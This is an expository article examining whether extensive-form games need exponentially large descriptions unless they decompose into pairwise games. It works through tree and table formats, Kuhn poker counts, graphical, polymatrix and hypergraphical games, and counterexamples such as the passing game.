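# Description size of many-player extensive-form games and the role of pairwise decomposition

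## The claim and the concepts it uses

Game theory studies situations in which several parties make choices and the result for each depends on what the others choose. Analysing such a situation first requires writing down who the players are, what each can do, what each knows when choosing, and how each fares at every possible outcome. This is often manageable with two players, but it can become the main obstacle with many, because each extra player multiplies the combinations of choices to account for.

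An *extensive-form game* is a game written as a tree of moves, the usual format for situations where timing and information matter, such as poker or bargaining. Researchers sometimes state that the size of such a game's description grows exponentially with the number of players unless the game splits into two-player games along the edges of a network. This statement is partly right.

### A small game as a tree

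Ann, Bob and Cal each own a café on the same square, and on Saturday night each of them decides whether to open on Sunday. An owner who stays shut earns 0. An owner who opens earns 6 if nobody else does and 2 if one other café is open, and loses 1 if all three are open. The three owners are the *players*, opening and staying shut are their *actions*, and the numbers are their *payoffs*. As a tree, with the payoffs at the right in the order Ann, Bob, Cal, the game looks like this:

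```
Ann ─┬─ open ── Bob ─┬─ open ── Cal ─┬─ open   -1, -1, -1
     │               │               └─ shut    2,  2,  0
     │               └─ shut ── Cal ─┬─ open    2,  0,  2
     │                               └─ shut    6,  0,  0
     └─ shut ── Bob ─┬─ open ── Cal ─┬─ open    0,  2,  2
                     │               └─ shut    0,  6,  0
                     └─ shut ── Cal ─┬─ open    0,  0,  6
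                                     └─ shut    0,  0,  0
```

Play starts at the left and follows one branch at each position until it reaches an end point, or *leaf*. Each of the eight leaves has three payoffs, so the tree has 24 in total.

The drawing puts Ann before Bob and Bob before Cal, although the owners decide at the same time. *Information sets* let the drawing represent this. An information set is a set of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. Bob does not know what Ann has chosen, so his two positions form one information set, and Cal's four positions form another. A player must have the same actions available at every position in an information set, because otherwise the player could use the available actions to tell the positions apart. Any simultaneous choice can be represented by having the players move in an arbitrary fixed order and grouping together the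 positions that differ only in choices the mover has not seen (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*).

Some trees also contain *chance moves*, which no player controls. Suppose it rains on Sunday with probability 0.3 and rain changes the takings. The tree then begins with a chance move that has two branches, each labelled with its probability, and each branch leads to a full copy of the café tree. The new tree has 16 leaves and 48 payoffs. If only Cal has a reliable forecast, Cal has two information sets of four positions each, one for rain and one for dry weather, while Ann and Bob still have one each.

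A game has *perfect recall* if no player ever forgets what they knew or did earlier. More exactly, all the positions in any one of a player's information sets must share the same history of that player's own earlier information sets and actions. This condition matters when a player moves more than once. Suppose Ann reconsiders at noon, after being open or shut all morning. Under perfect recall, her noon positions after a morning open can never share an information set with those after a morning shut. Perfect recall also keeps strategies simple. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can randomise separately at each information set and lose nothing compared with randomising over complete plans for the whole game.

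### The same game as a table

A *strategy* names an action for every information set at which the player might have to move. In the original café game each owner has a single information set, so a strategy is either "open" or "shut". The *normal form* of a game is a table that lists every player's payoff for every combination of strategies. For this game the table has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows and, again, 24 payoffs.

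| Ann | Bob | Cal | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff | Cal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | open | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| open | open | shut | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| open | shut | open | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| open | shut | shut | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| shut | open | open | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| shut | open | shut | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| shut | shut | open | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| shut | shut | shut | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is a *Nash equilibrium*, a choice of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Ann or Bob would drop from 2 to 0 by shutting, and Cal would drop from 0 to −1 by opening. The other two rows with exactly two open cafés are equilibria for the same reason.

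The tree and the table are the same size only because nobody sees anything before choosing. If Ann instead puts up her sign first, Bob sees it and decides, and Cal sees both signs before choosing, the tree keeps its shape and its 24 payoffs, but each position is now its own information set. But the table grows. Bob has two information sets and therefore four strategies (open whatever Ann does, copy Ann, do the opposite of Ann, stay shut whatever Ann does). Cal has four information sets and 2⁴ = 16 strategies. The table needs 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 rows, which is 384 payoffs. With a fourth owner who sees all three signs, the tree has 64 payoffs and the table has 131,072.

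This gap is general because each information set multiplies the number of a player's strategies by the number of actions available there. Garrido-Merchán gives the figures for Kuhn poker, a two-player poker game with three cards. Each player has six information sets with two actions at each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 strategies per player and a 64-by-64 normal-form table. The *sequence form*, which describes a strategy by weights on the player's own sequences of moves, needs only 13 variables per player. The gap becomes extreme in long games. *A Sampling-Based Approach to Computing Equilibria in Succinct Extensive-Form Games* (2012) notes that the number of situations a player may face can grow exponentially with the number of time steps, and the number of complete plans doubly exponentially.

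### Description size

The *description size* of a game is how many numbers or bits it takes to write the game down in a given format. The same game can have different sizes in different formats. The café game with visible signs, for example, has size 24 as a tree and 384 as a table. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2008) explain in *Games with Sequential Actions* that every format for finite games has an "induced normal form", a table that preserves properties such as the Nash equilibria, and that the tree is in general exponentially smaller than this table.

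Counting only the payoffs is a slight simplification for trees, because a full description also includes who moves where, the information sets and the chance probabilities. If every position offers at least two branches, a tree has fewer branching positions than leaves, so payoffs make up most of the description once there are more than a few players.

Some formats are shorter than both tree and table. In the original café game, an owner's payoff depends only on whether that owner opens and on how many others do, and the same rule holds for all three. Six numbers therefore describe the game: the payoffs from opening and from staying shut when none, one or both of the others open. Such games are called *symmetric*. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, describe them as the oldest class of games with a short description, going back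 to John von Neumann and John Nash. The six-number format is less general than the table. If Ann has loyal customers and earns more than the others from opening, six numbers can no longer express the game, but a table of the same size as before still can.

The size of a game is defined only relative to a format for describing it. A statement about size may concern one particular format or the smallest description of a given game possible in any format, and the two sizes can differ widely. The choice of format matters for games with many players. Àlvarez, Gabarro and Serna (2011), in *Equilibria problems on games*, treat how to represent such games as a fundamental question, both for one-shot games and for game trees.

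### The claim and its source

Piliouras, Sim and colleagues (2022) state the claim in a strong form in *Fast Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Ascent in Network Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games*. They study a learning rule in which players repeatedly adjust their strategies towards higher payoffs, in games where each player sits at a point of a network and plays a two-player game tree with each neighbour. Their introduction lists as one attraction of these network games that the description scales polynomially with the number of agents. But multi-agent extensive-form games that do not decompose into pairwise interactions, they write, "admit an exponentially large description with respect to the number of the agents". They use this claim as motivation, and their theorems on how fast the learning rule reaches a Nash equilibrium do not depend on it.

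A quantity grows *polynomially* with the number of players *n* if it is at most a constant times some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. It grows *exponentially* if each extra player multiplies it by roughly a fixed factor greater than one. If each player chooses once between two actions, the full payoff table has 2ⁿ rows with *n* payoffs each, or *n* · 2ⁿ numbers. If the game instead splits into a separate two-player game for every pair, each pair needs a two-by-two table with two payoffs per cell, or 8 numbers. The *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs then need 4*n*(*n* − 1) numbers in total.

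| Players | Numbers in the full table | Numbers in one small table per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 160 | 80 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 360 |
| 20 | 20,971,520 | 1,520 |
| 30 | 32,212,254,720 | 3,480 |

With three players, the two formats happen to need the same number of numbers. Going from 20 players to 21 raises the count in the right-hand column by 160 and the count in the middle column by about 23 million.

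The contrast therefore holds for tables, and other researchers specify that format when they state it. *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* describes an exponential input length, with one number for each combination of strategies. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) likewise links the exponential growth to the "utility tensors", or payoff tables. The sentence by Piliouras and colleagues is about game trees and names no format. Taken literally, it is almost trivial, since nearly any game has a long description in some wasteful format. They presumably mean that a game without pairwise structure *needs* a long description.

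For support they cite Kearns, Littman and Singh (2001), *Graphical Models for Game Theory*, but that paper is about one-shot games, in which all players choose once, at the same time. Kearns and colleagues start from the "tabular form" of such a game, which has *n* tables of 2ⁿ entries each when every player has two actions. They propose a shorter format for cases where each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours in a graph. They set aside games with several stages in a footnote, which mentions extensive-form games only as an example of the *compact* representations that already exist for such games.

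The citation is still of some use, because a one-shot game is also a game tree, as the cafés show. With *n* owners choosing blindly between two actions, the tree has 2ⁿ leaves. Whatever holds for tables of one-shot games therefore carries over to the trees that represent them, but this covers only some games. Kearns and colleagues describe their definitions as "entirely representational", because any game fits their format if one connects every player to every other and keeps the original tables. Sometimes no shorter description is possible in that format. Their short descriptions also don't require payoffs to be split into pairwise games. A player with three neighbours may have a payoff that depends on all four actions jointly, in a way no sum of two-player games reproduces, and the description stays short as long as no player has many neighbours.

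Blum, Shelton and Koller (2006) state the point about trees more carefully in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*. They write that the description length of extensive-form games "can also grow exponentially with the number ...", and add that in many situations the large tree has a more compact representation. "Can" here means only that some families of games have trees that grow this fast. The stronger claim covers every game that does not split into pairs, so a single family of non-pairwise games with short descriptions would refute it.

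The claim also has two parts, and either can be false without the other. The first is that pairwise structure is necessary for a short description, and the second is that it is sufficient. Although *n* players form at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, this bound does not establish the second part. In a network of sequential games, each pair plays a whole game tree, and the number of pairs does not limit the size of those trees.

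## Why a game tree can grow exponentially with the number of players

A game tree lists a payoff for every player at every leaf, so its size depends mainly on the number of leaves. Suppose *n* players each move once, in a fixed order, and each has *m* actions. The first player's move creates *m* branches, and each later player's move splits every branch into *m*, so the finished tree has *m*ⁿ leaves and *n* · *m*ⁿ payoffs. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (Preto, Fermé and Finger, 2022) gives the same formula for the payoff table of a one-shot game.

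If each player has two actions, the tree has 10,240 payoffs for ten players and 20,971,520 for twenty, the same totals as the full tables in the previous section. With three actions each, a tree for twenty players has almost 70 billion.

This count is the same whatever the players can see, because information sets don't remove any leaves.

### Most of these games have no short description

A counting argument proves that most games have no pattern in their payoffs that would allow a much shorter description than the full list. When the payoffs do follow a pattern, a better format might describe them in a few lines.

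If each payoff takes *b* bits, the full list takes *L* = *b* · *n* · *m*ⁿ bits, so there are 2ᴸ different games on the same tree. Any format must give different games different descriptions, since otherwise a reader could not recover the game. But there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 strings with fewer than *k* bits. With *k* = *L* − 10, this means that fewer than one game in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list.

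In a game with twenty players, each player has two actions and every payoff is either 0 or 1. Listing each player's payoff for every combination of actions takes 20,971,520 bits, or about 2.6 megabytes. In any given format, fewer than one in 2^10,000,000 of these games has a description half that long.

The description size still grows exponentially with the number of players when equivalent games are counted as the same. Renaming the players and their actions turns one list of payoffs into at most 20! × 2²⁰ others, so a format that ignored names would save about 81 bits. A format could also drop the part of each payoff that the player's own action cannot change. In a one-shot game with two actions per player, a player's choice depends only on the difference between the two payoffs for each combination of the others' actions, so half as many numbers are enough.

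However, the counting argument is about proportions, so it doesn't determine how long the description of any particular game must be. Games that split into pairs are a tiny minority. For ten players with two actions each, there are 2²⁸⁸⁰ ways to fill the 360 entries of the pairwise tables with one-byte numbers, compared with 2⁸¹⁹²⁰ ways to fill the full table. Every other short format also covers only a tiny minority, though possibly a different one. The argument therefore supports the claim for typical games and in the worst case, but leaves open whether pairwise games are the only exceptions. The games people study are also far from random, since they usually have rules that a person can state.

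### Kuhn poker with more players in one pot

Kuhn poker, the small card game from the previous section, can be played by any number of players *n*. Each player puts one chip into a shared pot and receives one card from a deck of *n* + 1 cards, so one card stays hidden. *α-Rank* (2019) uses this deck for three and four players. Until someone bets, each player in turn either checks, adding nothing to the pot, or bets one more chip. After a bet, each of the other players either calls by adding a chip or folds and gives up the hand. Nobody can raise. The remaining player with the highest card wins the pot.

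The first player can receive any of *n* + 1 cards, the second any of the remaining *n*, and so on down to two for the last player, which makes (*n* + 1)! deals. In the betting, either everyone checks, or one of the *n* players bets first and the other *n* − 1 each call or fold. Each deal therefore has 1 + *n* · 2ⁿ⁻¹ betting lines, and each combination of a deal and a betting line is a leaf.

| Players | Deals | Betting lines per deal | Leaves |
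|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 | 24 | 13 | 312 |
| 4 | 120 | 33 | 3,960 |
| 5 | 720 | 81 | 58,320 |
| 6 | 5,040 | 193 | 972,720 |

Published counts agree with the first three rows. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) lists 30 leaves for two players, and *Team Correlated Equilibria in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games via Tree Decompositions* (2021) lists 312 for three and 3,960 for four. The betting formula also matches the count for a larger deck. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (2020) reports 99,792 leaves for four players with nine cards, which is 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 deals times 33 betting lines. The figures for five and six players come from the formula.

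The counts of all positions, including leaves, also fit. Each deal in the three-player game has 12 decision positions and 13 leaves. With 24 deals and one chance move at the start, this makes 601 positions, the number Ganzfried (2026) gives in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*. With three cards, there are 6 deals and 151 positions, as in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026). These totals depend slightly on how the tree represents the deal. The two-player tree has 55 positions if a single chance move deals both cards, and 58 if the cards are dealt one at a time.

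The tree grows faster than exponentially. Adding the third player multiplies the number of leaves by about 10, and adding the sixth multiplies it by about 17. The number of betting lines slightly more than doubles with each player, as in the simple count of *m*ⁿ. The rest of the growth comes from the deals, because each new player also adds a card. A larger deck also adds leaves when the number of players stays the same. Three players with twelve cards have 17,160 leaves, more than four players with five cards.

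Because the players in this game share a pot, they all follow the same path through the tree. If each pair among six players instead played its own two-player game, the 15 trees would have only 450 leaves in total.

Kuhn poker is also an example of a game whose tree can be much larger than its shortest description. One paragraph of rules determines every payoff for any number of players, so the game is not one of those that are incompressible by the counting argument. With six players, however, an algorithm that works through the tree leaf by leaf still has to process 972,720 leaves.

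### From trees to strategy tables

Converting a tree into a table of strategies causes a second kind of growth, as in the café game with visible signs. If five players move in turn, each choosing between two actions after seeing all earlier moves, the tree has 2⁵ = 32 leaves and 160 payoffs. In order of play, the players have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 information sets, so the table has 2¹⁺²⁺⁴⁺⁸⁺¹⁶ = 2³¹ rows, or more than two billion.

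A standard remedy is the *reduced* normal form, which merges strategies that differ only at positions the player's own earlier moves rule out. It helps a little in Kuhn poker, where a player who bets never has to respond to someone else's bet. In the two-player version, it cuts the first player's strategies from 64 to 27. But it doesn't help in the five-player example, because nobody moves twice. Hou, Cao and Dang (2025) note in *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* that exponential growth remains a problem in general.

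This difference in size limits which games researchers can solve. Ganzfried (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, points out that several algorithms in Gambit, a software package for game theory, first convert the tree into a table, which is feasible only for tiny games. In three-player Kuhn poker, each player has 16 information sets and therefore 65,536 strategies. The tree has 312 leaves, but the table would have 2⁴⁸ rows, or about 281 trillion.

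The sequence form avoids the table. A *sequence* is the list of a player's own actions on the way to some position, including the empty list at the start. A player gives each sequence a weight, the product of the probabilities of the actions in it, instead of giving a probability to every complete strategy. Suppose the first player in two-player Kuhn poker holds the Queen, bets with probability 0.2 and otherwise checks. If the opponent bets after a check, the first player calls with probability 0.5 and otherwise folds. The weights are 0.2 for "bet", 0.8 for "check", and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 each for "check, then call" and "check, then fold".

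A set of weights is a valid strategy if no weight is negative, the empty sequence has weight 1, and the weights of the continuations at every information set add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there. In the example, 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The last condition relies on perfect recall. If a player could forget earlier moves, several sequences might lead to the same information set, and there would be no single weight for the continuations to add up to.

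A player has one sequence for each action at each information set, plus the empty sequence. The number of sequences is therefore a sum over information sets, whereas the number of strategies is a product. In Kuhn poker with *n* players and *n* + 1 cards, each player has (*n* + 1) · 2ⁿ⁻¹ information sets. Across all players, this gives 12, 48 and 160 information sets for two, three and four players, matching the totals in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026).

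| Players in Kuhn poker | Leaves | Sequences per player | Strategies per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 13 | 64 |
| 3 | 312 | 33 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 3,960 | 81 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 5 | 58,320 | 193 | 2⁹⁶ |
| 6 | 972,720 | 449 | 2²²⁴ |

Schwarz, Li and colleagues, in *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026), credit the sequence form to Romanovskii (1962) and Bernhard von Stengel (1996). Before von Stengel, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo had also used weights of this kind in a method for two-player games, but the method's number of constraints could still grow exponentially. According to *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017), the size of the sequence form is linear in the size of the tree for any number of players.

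That linear size depends on how one stores the payoffs. A full array with a cell for every combination of sequences would have 33³ = 35,937 cells in three-player Kuhn poker, of which only 312 correspond to leaves. In the four-player game, it would have 81⁴, or about 43 million, of which only 3,960 correspond to leaves. A sensible implementation leaves out the other cells because their sequences cannot occur together, for example because two players would hold the same card.

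The sequence form can be somewhat smaller than the tree. If several leaves differ only in a chance event that no player observes, they share the same sequences, and one cell can hold the sum of their payoffs weighted by probability. For example, if none of the three café owners has a weather forecast, the 16 leaves of the game with rain need only 8 cells.

But none of this reduces the growth that comes from the number of players. A player's expected payoff is still a sum over every leaf, in which each term is the payoff at that leaf times the chance probabilities and one weight per player. In a one-shot game with twenty players and two actions each, every player has three sequences, so 60 weights describe everybody's strategy, but the game still has 20,971,520 payoffs.

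### Many players in a small tree

More players do not always mean a large tree. In the *passing game*, players take turns and each either stops the game or passes. If everyone passes, all receive 1. If anyone stops, the game ends at once and all receive 0. With three players, the tree looks like this:

```
Player 1 ─┬─ pass ── Player 2 ─┬─ pass ── Player 3 ─┬─ pass   1, 1, 1
          │                    │                    └─ stop   0, 0, 0
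          │                    └─ stop   0, 0, 0
          └─ stop   0, 0, 0
```

In the passing game, each additional player adds one leaf to the tree. With 20 players the tree has 21 leaves and 420 payoffs, and with 100 it has 101 leaves and 10,100 payoffs. With three or more players, no sum of two-player payoffs can reproduce these payoffs, as the section on testing for pairwise structure proves. The game is therefore a counterexample to the claim as Piliouras and colleagues word it.

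The order of play keeps this tree small. Suppose the 20 players instead choose between "stop" and "pass" at the same time, with the same payoffs. The strategy table doesn't change, and still has two strategies per player and 1,048,576 rows. But a stop no longer ends the game, and a tree in which all 20 players always choose also has 1,048,576 leaves, so trees of very different sizes can represent the same table.

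If every path through a tree has at most *d* moves, including chance moves, and every move offers at most *b* choices, the tree has at most *b*ᵈ leaves, whatever the number of players. Each leaf has one payoff for each of the *n* players, so the tree has at most *n* · *b*ᵈ payoffs.

The earlier binary tree with five moves per path and 32 leaves, where each level belonged to one of five players, illustrates this. Its 31 decision positions could instead belong to 31 different players. The tree would still have 32 leaves, and the number of payoffs would increase only from 160 to 992, because only five of the 31 players would move in any one play of the game. If all 31 moved on every path, with two actions each, the tree would have 2³¹ leaves.

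When the number of choices per move is limited, a tree can grow exponentially with the number of players only if its paths get longer as players are added. If each player moves only a few times, many players must therefore move on the same path. The tree does not grow exponentially if path length grows only logarithmically. For instance, if the longest path has 3 · log₂ *n* moves with two choices each, the tree has at most *n*³ leaves.

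This also explains why Hou (2026), in *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria*, writes that the number of players "does not directly impact the game size", which seems to contradict the usual claim. In the paper's random test games, players take turns up to a preset path length, so adding a player gives the others fewer turns without making the paths longer. Longer paths do make the game larger. In one set of games with three players and two actions, the system of equations has dimension 49 for paths of five moves, and the dimension roughly doubles with each further move, reaching 385 at eight.

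Chance moves can also lengthen the paths. Schwarz and colleagues study games in which some actions are randomly unavailable, and convert them into ordinary trees by inserting a chance move before each decision. If a decision has two actions and at least one is always available, the chance move and the decision together produce four branches instead of two. A two-player game with ten such decisions on every path grows from 1,024 leaves to 1,048,576 without any new players.

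When choices are limited, exponential growth requires long paths, but long paths do not guarantee it. A second set of test games by Hou, with four players, has dimension 61 when the longest path has 10 moves and only 241 when it has 40. In the passing game with 20 players, the longest path has 20 moves and the bound allows 2²⁰ leaves, but the tree has only 21 because one of the two branches at every position ends the game. Any tree in which 20 players each have a real choice has at least 21 leaves, because each player needs at least one position with two or more branches and every such position adds at least one leaf.

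## One-shot games with short descriptions: graphical and polymatrix games

A one-shot game with *n* players and *m* actions each has a full table of *n* · *m*ⁿ payoffs, which can represent any way that one player's payoff depends on everyone else's choices. Many games have simpler payoffs that allow a short description. For example, a shopkeeper may be affected only by the shops next door. Or every shop in town may affect the shopkeeper, but the amount lost to each competitor doesn't depend on what the other competitors do.

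### Graphical games

Kearns and colleagues propose a shorter format, the *graphical game*. It consists of a graph with one node per player and a payoff table for each player. A player's payoff depends only on their own action and the actions of their neighbours, the players joined to them by an edge, so their table covers only those actions.

A player with *d* neighbours has a table of *m*ᵈ⁺¹ entries, covering the actions of *d* + 1 players. If nobody has more than *d* neighbours, the whole description needs at most *n* · *m*ᵈ⁺¹ numbers. Kearns and colleagues count the entries for two actions, and *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (Ortiz, 2014) gives the formula for any number of actions. Both include the player in the neighbourhood, so their *k* is *d* + 1 here.

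If each player has two actions and three neighbours, describing the game takes 20 × 2⁴ = 320 numbers for 20 players and 640 for 40. With the numbers of actions and neighbours fixed, the description grows linearly with the number of players rather than exponentially.

Blum and colleagues illustrate the saving with an example from Vickrey and Koller (2002). A road runs north to south with *L* plots on each side, 2*L* in all. Each plot's owner builds a factory, homes or a shopping mall, and cares only about what is built on their own plot, the plots to the north and south, and the one across the road. For example, nobody wants to build homes next to a factory. An owner's table covers at most four owners' choices, so it has at most 3⁴ = 81 entries, compared with 3²ᴸ in the full table.

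With ten plots on each side, the full table has about 3.5 billion entries for each of the 20 owners. In the graphical format, the four owners at the ends of the road have two neighbours and need 27 numbers each. The other 16 need 81 each, for a total of 1,404. Adding one more plot on each side adds 162 numbers to the graphical format but makes each owner's full table nine times as large. A tree for the 20 owners also has about 3.5 billion leaves, because it branches at every owner's move even though each choice matters to at most three other owners.

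Distant players can still influence each other indirectly. If the owner at the northern end builds a factory, the next owner may switch from homes to a mall, which may change the best choice for the owner after that.

The description's length depends mainly on the maximum number of neighbours any player has. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the most interesting cases are those where this maximum is constant or grows only logarithmically with the number of players. If each player has two actions and log₂ *n* neighbours, the formula gives 2*n*² numbers. For 1,024 players with ten neighbours each, this is about 2.1 million numbers, while the full table has more than 10³⁰⁰.

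A graphical game can still require a large payoff table if just one player has many neighbours. Suppose 19 market stalls each deal only with the same wholesaler, and all 20 players have two actions. The average player has fewer than two neighbours, but the wholesaler has 19, so the wholesaler's payoff table has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries.

A directed graph can shorten the description if influence runs only one way. Blum and colleagues draw an arrow from one player to another when the first player's action affects the second player's payoff. Each player's table then covers only that player's own action and the actions of players with arrows pointing to them. If the wholesaler's choice affects the stalls but their choices do not affect the wholesaler, the wholesaler needs two numbers and each stall needs four, for a total of 78.

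### Polymatrix games

In a *polymatrix game*, every pair of players plays a two-player game, and a player's payoff is the sum of what they receive in all of these games. If *a*ᵢ is the action of player *i*, the payoff is

*u*ᵢ(*a*) = Σⱼ *u*ᵢⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all players *j* other than *i*, and *u*ᵢⱼ is player *i*'s payoff in the game with *j*. Simon and Apt (2012), in *Social Network Games*, describe the same condition in words: the influence of one player's choice on another player's payoff does not depend on what the remaining players choose.

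Players must also use the same strategy in all their two-player games. Rubinstein (2016) states this condition explicitly in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*. Without it, the game would be a collection of unrelated two-player games.

The café game from the first section comes close to being a polymatrix game. An owner who opens earns 6 alone, 2 if one other café is open and −1 if both are. The first competitor therefore costs the owner 4, but the second costs only 3. If the last payoff were −2, each competitor would cost 4 and the game would split into pairs. Each owner would receive these payoffs in the game with each of the other two:

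| Own choice | Other café opens | Other café stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| open | −1 | 3 |
| shut | 0 | 0 |

An owner who opens alone would get 3 + 3 = 6. An owner with one competitor would get 3 − 1 = 2, and an owner with two would get −1 − 1 = −2. Other splits give the same totals. For instance, Ann could receive 1 more for opening in her game with Bob and 1 less for opening in her game with Cal.

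Payoff terms that depend only on a player's own action also fit this format. In the games that Simon and Apt study, each player chooses one product or none. A player who adopts a product receives the total weight of the neighbours who chose the same one, minus a threshold that represents resistance to adopting it. To write this as a polymatrix game, Simon and Apt divide the threshold equally among the player's two-player games. Suppose a player in a group of four has a threshold of 0.3 and two neighbours, with weights 0.5 and 0.4, who have both bought the same phone. Buying that phone then gives 0.5 − 0.1 and 0.4 − 0.1 in the games with the neighbours, and −0.1 in the game with the fourth player. The sum is 0.6, which equals the total weight of 0.9 minus the threshold.

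A two-player game with *m* actions per player has *m*² cells with two payoffs each, so every edge needs 2*m*² numbers. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) uses this format, with one payoff matrix for each player in each interaction. Pairs that do not interact have matrices of zeros, which can be omitted. If all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs interact, the total is *n*(*n* − 1)*m*² numbers. For 20 players with two actions each, this is the 1,520 numbers from the first section.

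The description can still be long if players have many strategies, because the formula contains *m*². A player in three-player Kuhn poker has 65,536 strategies, and a single edge between two players with that many strategies requires more than eight billion numbers.

Polymatrix games are more than thirty years older than graphical games. Later papers usually credit them to Janovskaja (also spelled Yanovskaya), who wrote *Equilibrium points in polymatrix games* (1968) in Russian. Nash had already proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but Howson's *Equilibria of Polymatrix Games* (1972) gave a constructive proof for polymatrix games, which also provides a way to find one.

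The games go by several names. *Separable Games* (Arditti, Como and Fagnani, 2020) calls them pairwise-separable network games. *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games* (Cai and Daskalakis) studies "separable" games in which the players' payoffs add up to zero, and credits this class to a 1998 paper by Bregman and Fokin.

### Two different savings

Graphical games are short because few players matter to each player, and polymatrix games are short because the effects of different players add up. A game can have both properties, only one of them, or neither. For 20 players with two actions each, the sizes are:

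| Who affects a player's payoff | Effects may combine in any way | Effects add up over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 others | 20,971,520 | 1,520 |
| Three neighbours | 320 | 240 |

The last figure is for a polymatrix game in which each player has three neighbours, so there are 30 edges with 8 numbers each. These counts exclude the graph itself, which takes only one bit per pair of players to record, or 190 bits here.

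The number of actions determines which of the two properties saves more. With 20 players and ten actions each, the graphical game with three neighbours per player needs 20 × 10⁴ = 200,000 numbers, while the polymatrix game on all 190 pairs needs only 38,000. The graphical game has the shorter description only when each player has at most four actions.

Suppose 20 friends each choose between two messaging apps, and everyone gains one point for each friend who chooses the same app. This is a polymatrix game on a *complete* graph, which has an edge between every pair of players. Because each player's choice affects all the others, the graphical format saves no space, while the polymatrix format needs only 1,520 numbers.

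*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) uses polymatrix games for its experiments with larger numbers of players. Its method uses a graph of which players affect which payoffs. If this graph were built directly from a polymatrix game, the graph's *treewidth*, a measure of how far it is from being a tree, could become very large. The paper therefore adds two players for each edge, each with only one action, to represent the pairwise payoffs separately. The enlarged game is strategically equivalent to the original, but it is no longer a polymatrix game.

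In a *best-shot public-goods game*, each player can have few neighbours, but the neighbours' effects on the player's payoff are not additive. In the version that Arditti and colleagues describe, each player decides whether to buy something that the neighbours can borrow. If it is a ladder that costs *c*, where *c* is between 0 and 1, a player who buys one gets 1 − *c*. A player who doesn't buy one gets 1 if at least one neighbour does, and 0 otherwise.

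A household that has two neighbours and does not buy a ladder gets a payoff of 0 if neither neighbour buys one and 1 if one or both do, because a second ladder is of no extra use. A sum of two-player games cannot reproduce these payoffs, because it would add the neighbours' separate effects and give 2 when both buy. The same argument applies to any player with two or more neighbours.

If 20 households have three neighbours each, the graphical format still needs only 320 numbers. The best-shot game is therefore another counterexample to the claim that a short description requires pairwise structure. Unlike the passing game, it has a large tree, with 1,048,576 leaves for 20 households.

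In one class of games, a sparse graph does force the effects to add up. A *potential game* has a single function of everyone's actions, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. *Graphical Potential Games* (Ortiz, 2018) studies potential games on graphs where no two neighbours of the same player are neighbours of each other, such as trees and grids. The payoffs in these games are always sums over pairs, apart from terms that don't depend on the player's own action. A potential game on a grid with two actions and four neighbours per player therefore needs at most 16 numbers per player for its pairwise payoffs, while a general graphical game needs 32.

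### Sums over small groups

A *hypergraphical game* combines the ideas of graphical and polymatrix games. Players belong to groups that may overlap, and each group has a payoff table for each of its members. A player's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from all their groups. Ortiz credits this format to a 2005 paper by Papadimitriou.

Describing the payoffs of a group of *g* players takes *g* · *m*ᵍ numbers. If every group is a pair, the game is a polymatrix game with 2*m*² numbers per edge. If there is a single group containing every player, the description is the full payoff table. A graphical game has one group for each player, made up of that player and their neighbours, and only that player receives a payoff from it.

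The description's size grows exponentially only with the size of the groups. Twenty players can form 1,140 groups of three, so even if every group matters, the description needs 1,140 × 24 = 27,360 numbers when each player has two actions. In general, *n* players can form at most *n*ᵍ groups of size *g*, so for any fixed *g* the description grows only polynomially with the number of players.

Some games have short descriptions as sums over groups of players but not as graphical or polymatrix games. Arditti and colleagues describe a game in which people choose between two technologies. Each person benefits from every other person who makes the same choice, and receives a bonus if all their close collaborators also make that choice. Suppose there are 20 people with three close collaborators each. The graphical format needs the full payoff table because everybody affects everybody else. The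 polymatrix format cannot represent the game because the bonus depends on all three collaborators at once and does not split into pairwise payoffs.

Written as a sum over groups, however, this game needs only 80 numbers per person, or 1,600 for all 20 people. Each person needs one table of 16 numbers for the group formed with their three collaborators, which can also include the ordinary benefits from those three, and a table of four numbers for each of the other 16 people. Arditti and colleagues also prove that every game has a unique smallest set of groups of this kind, which is useful for testing whether a game splits into pairs.

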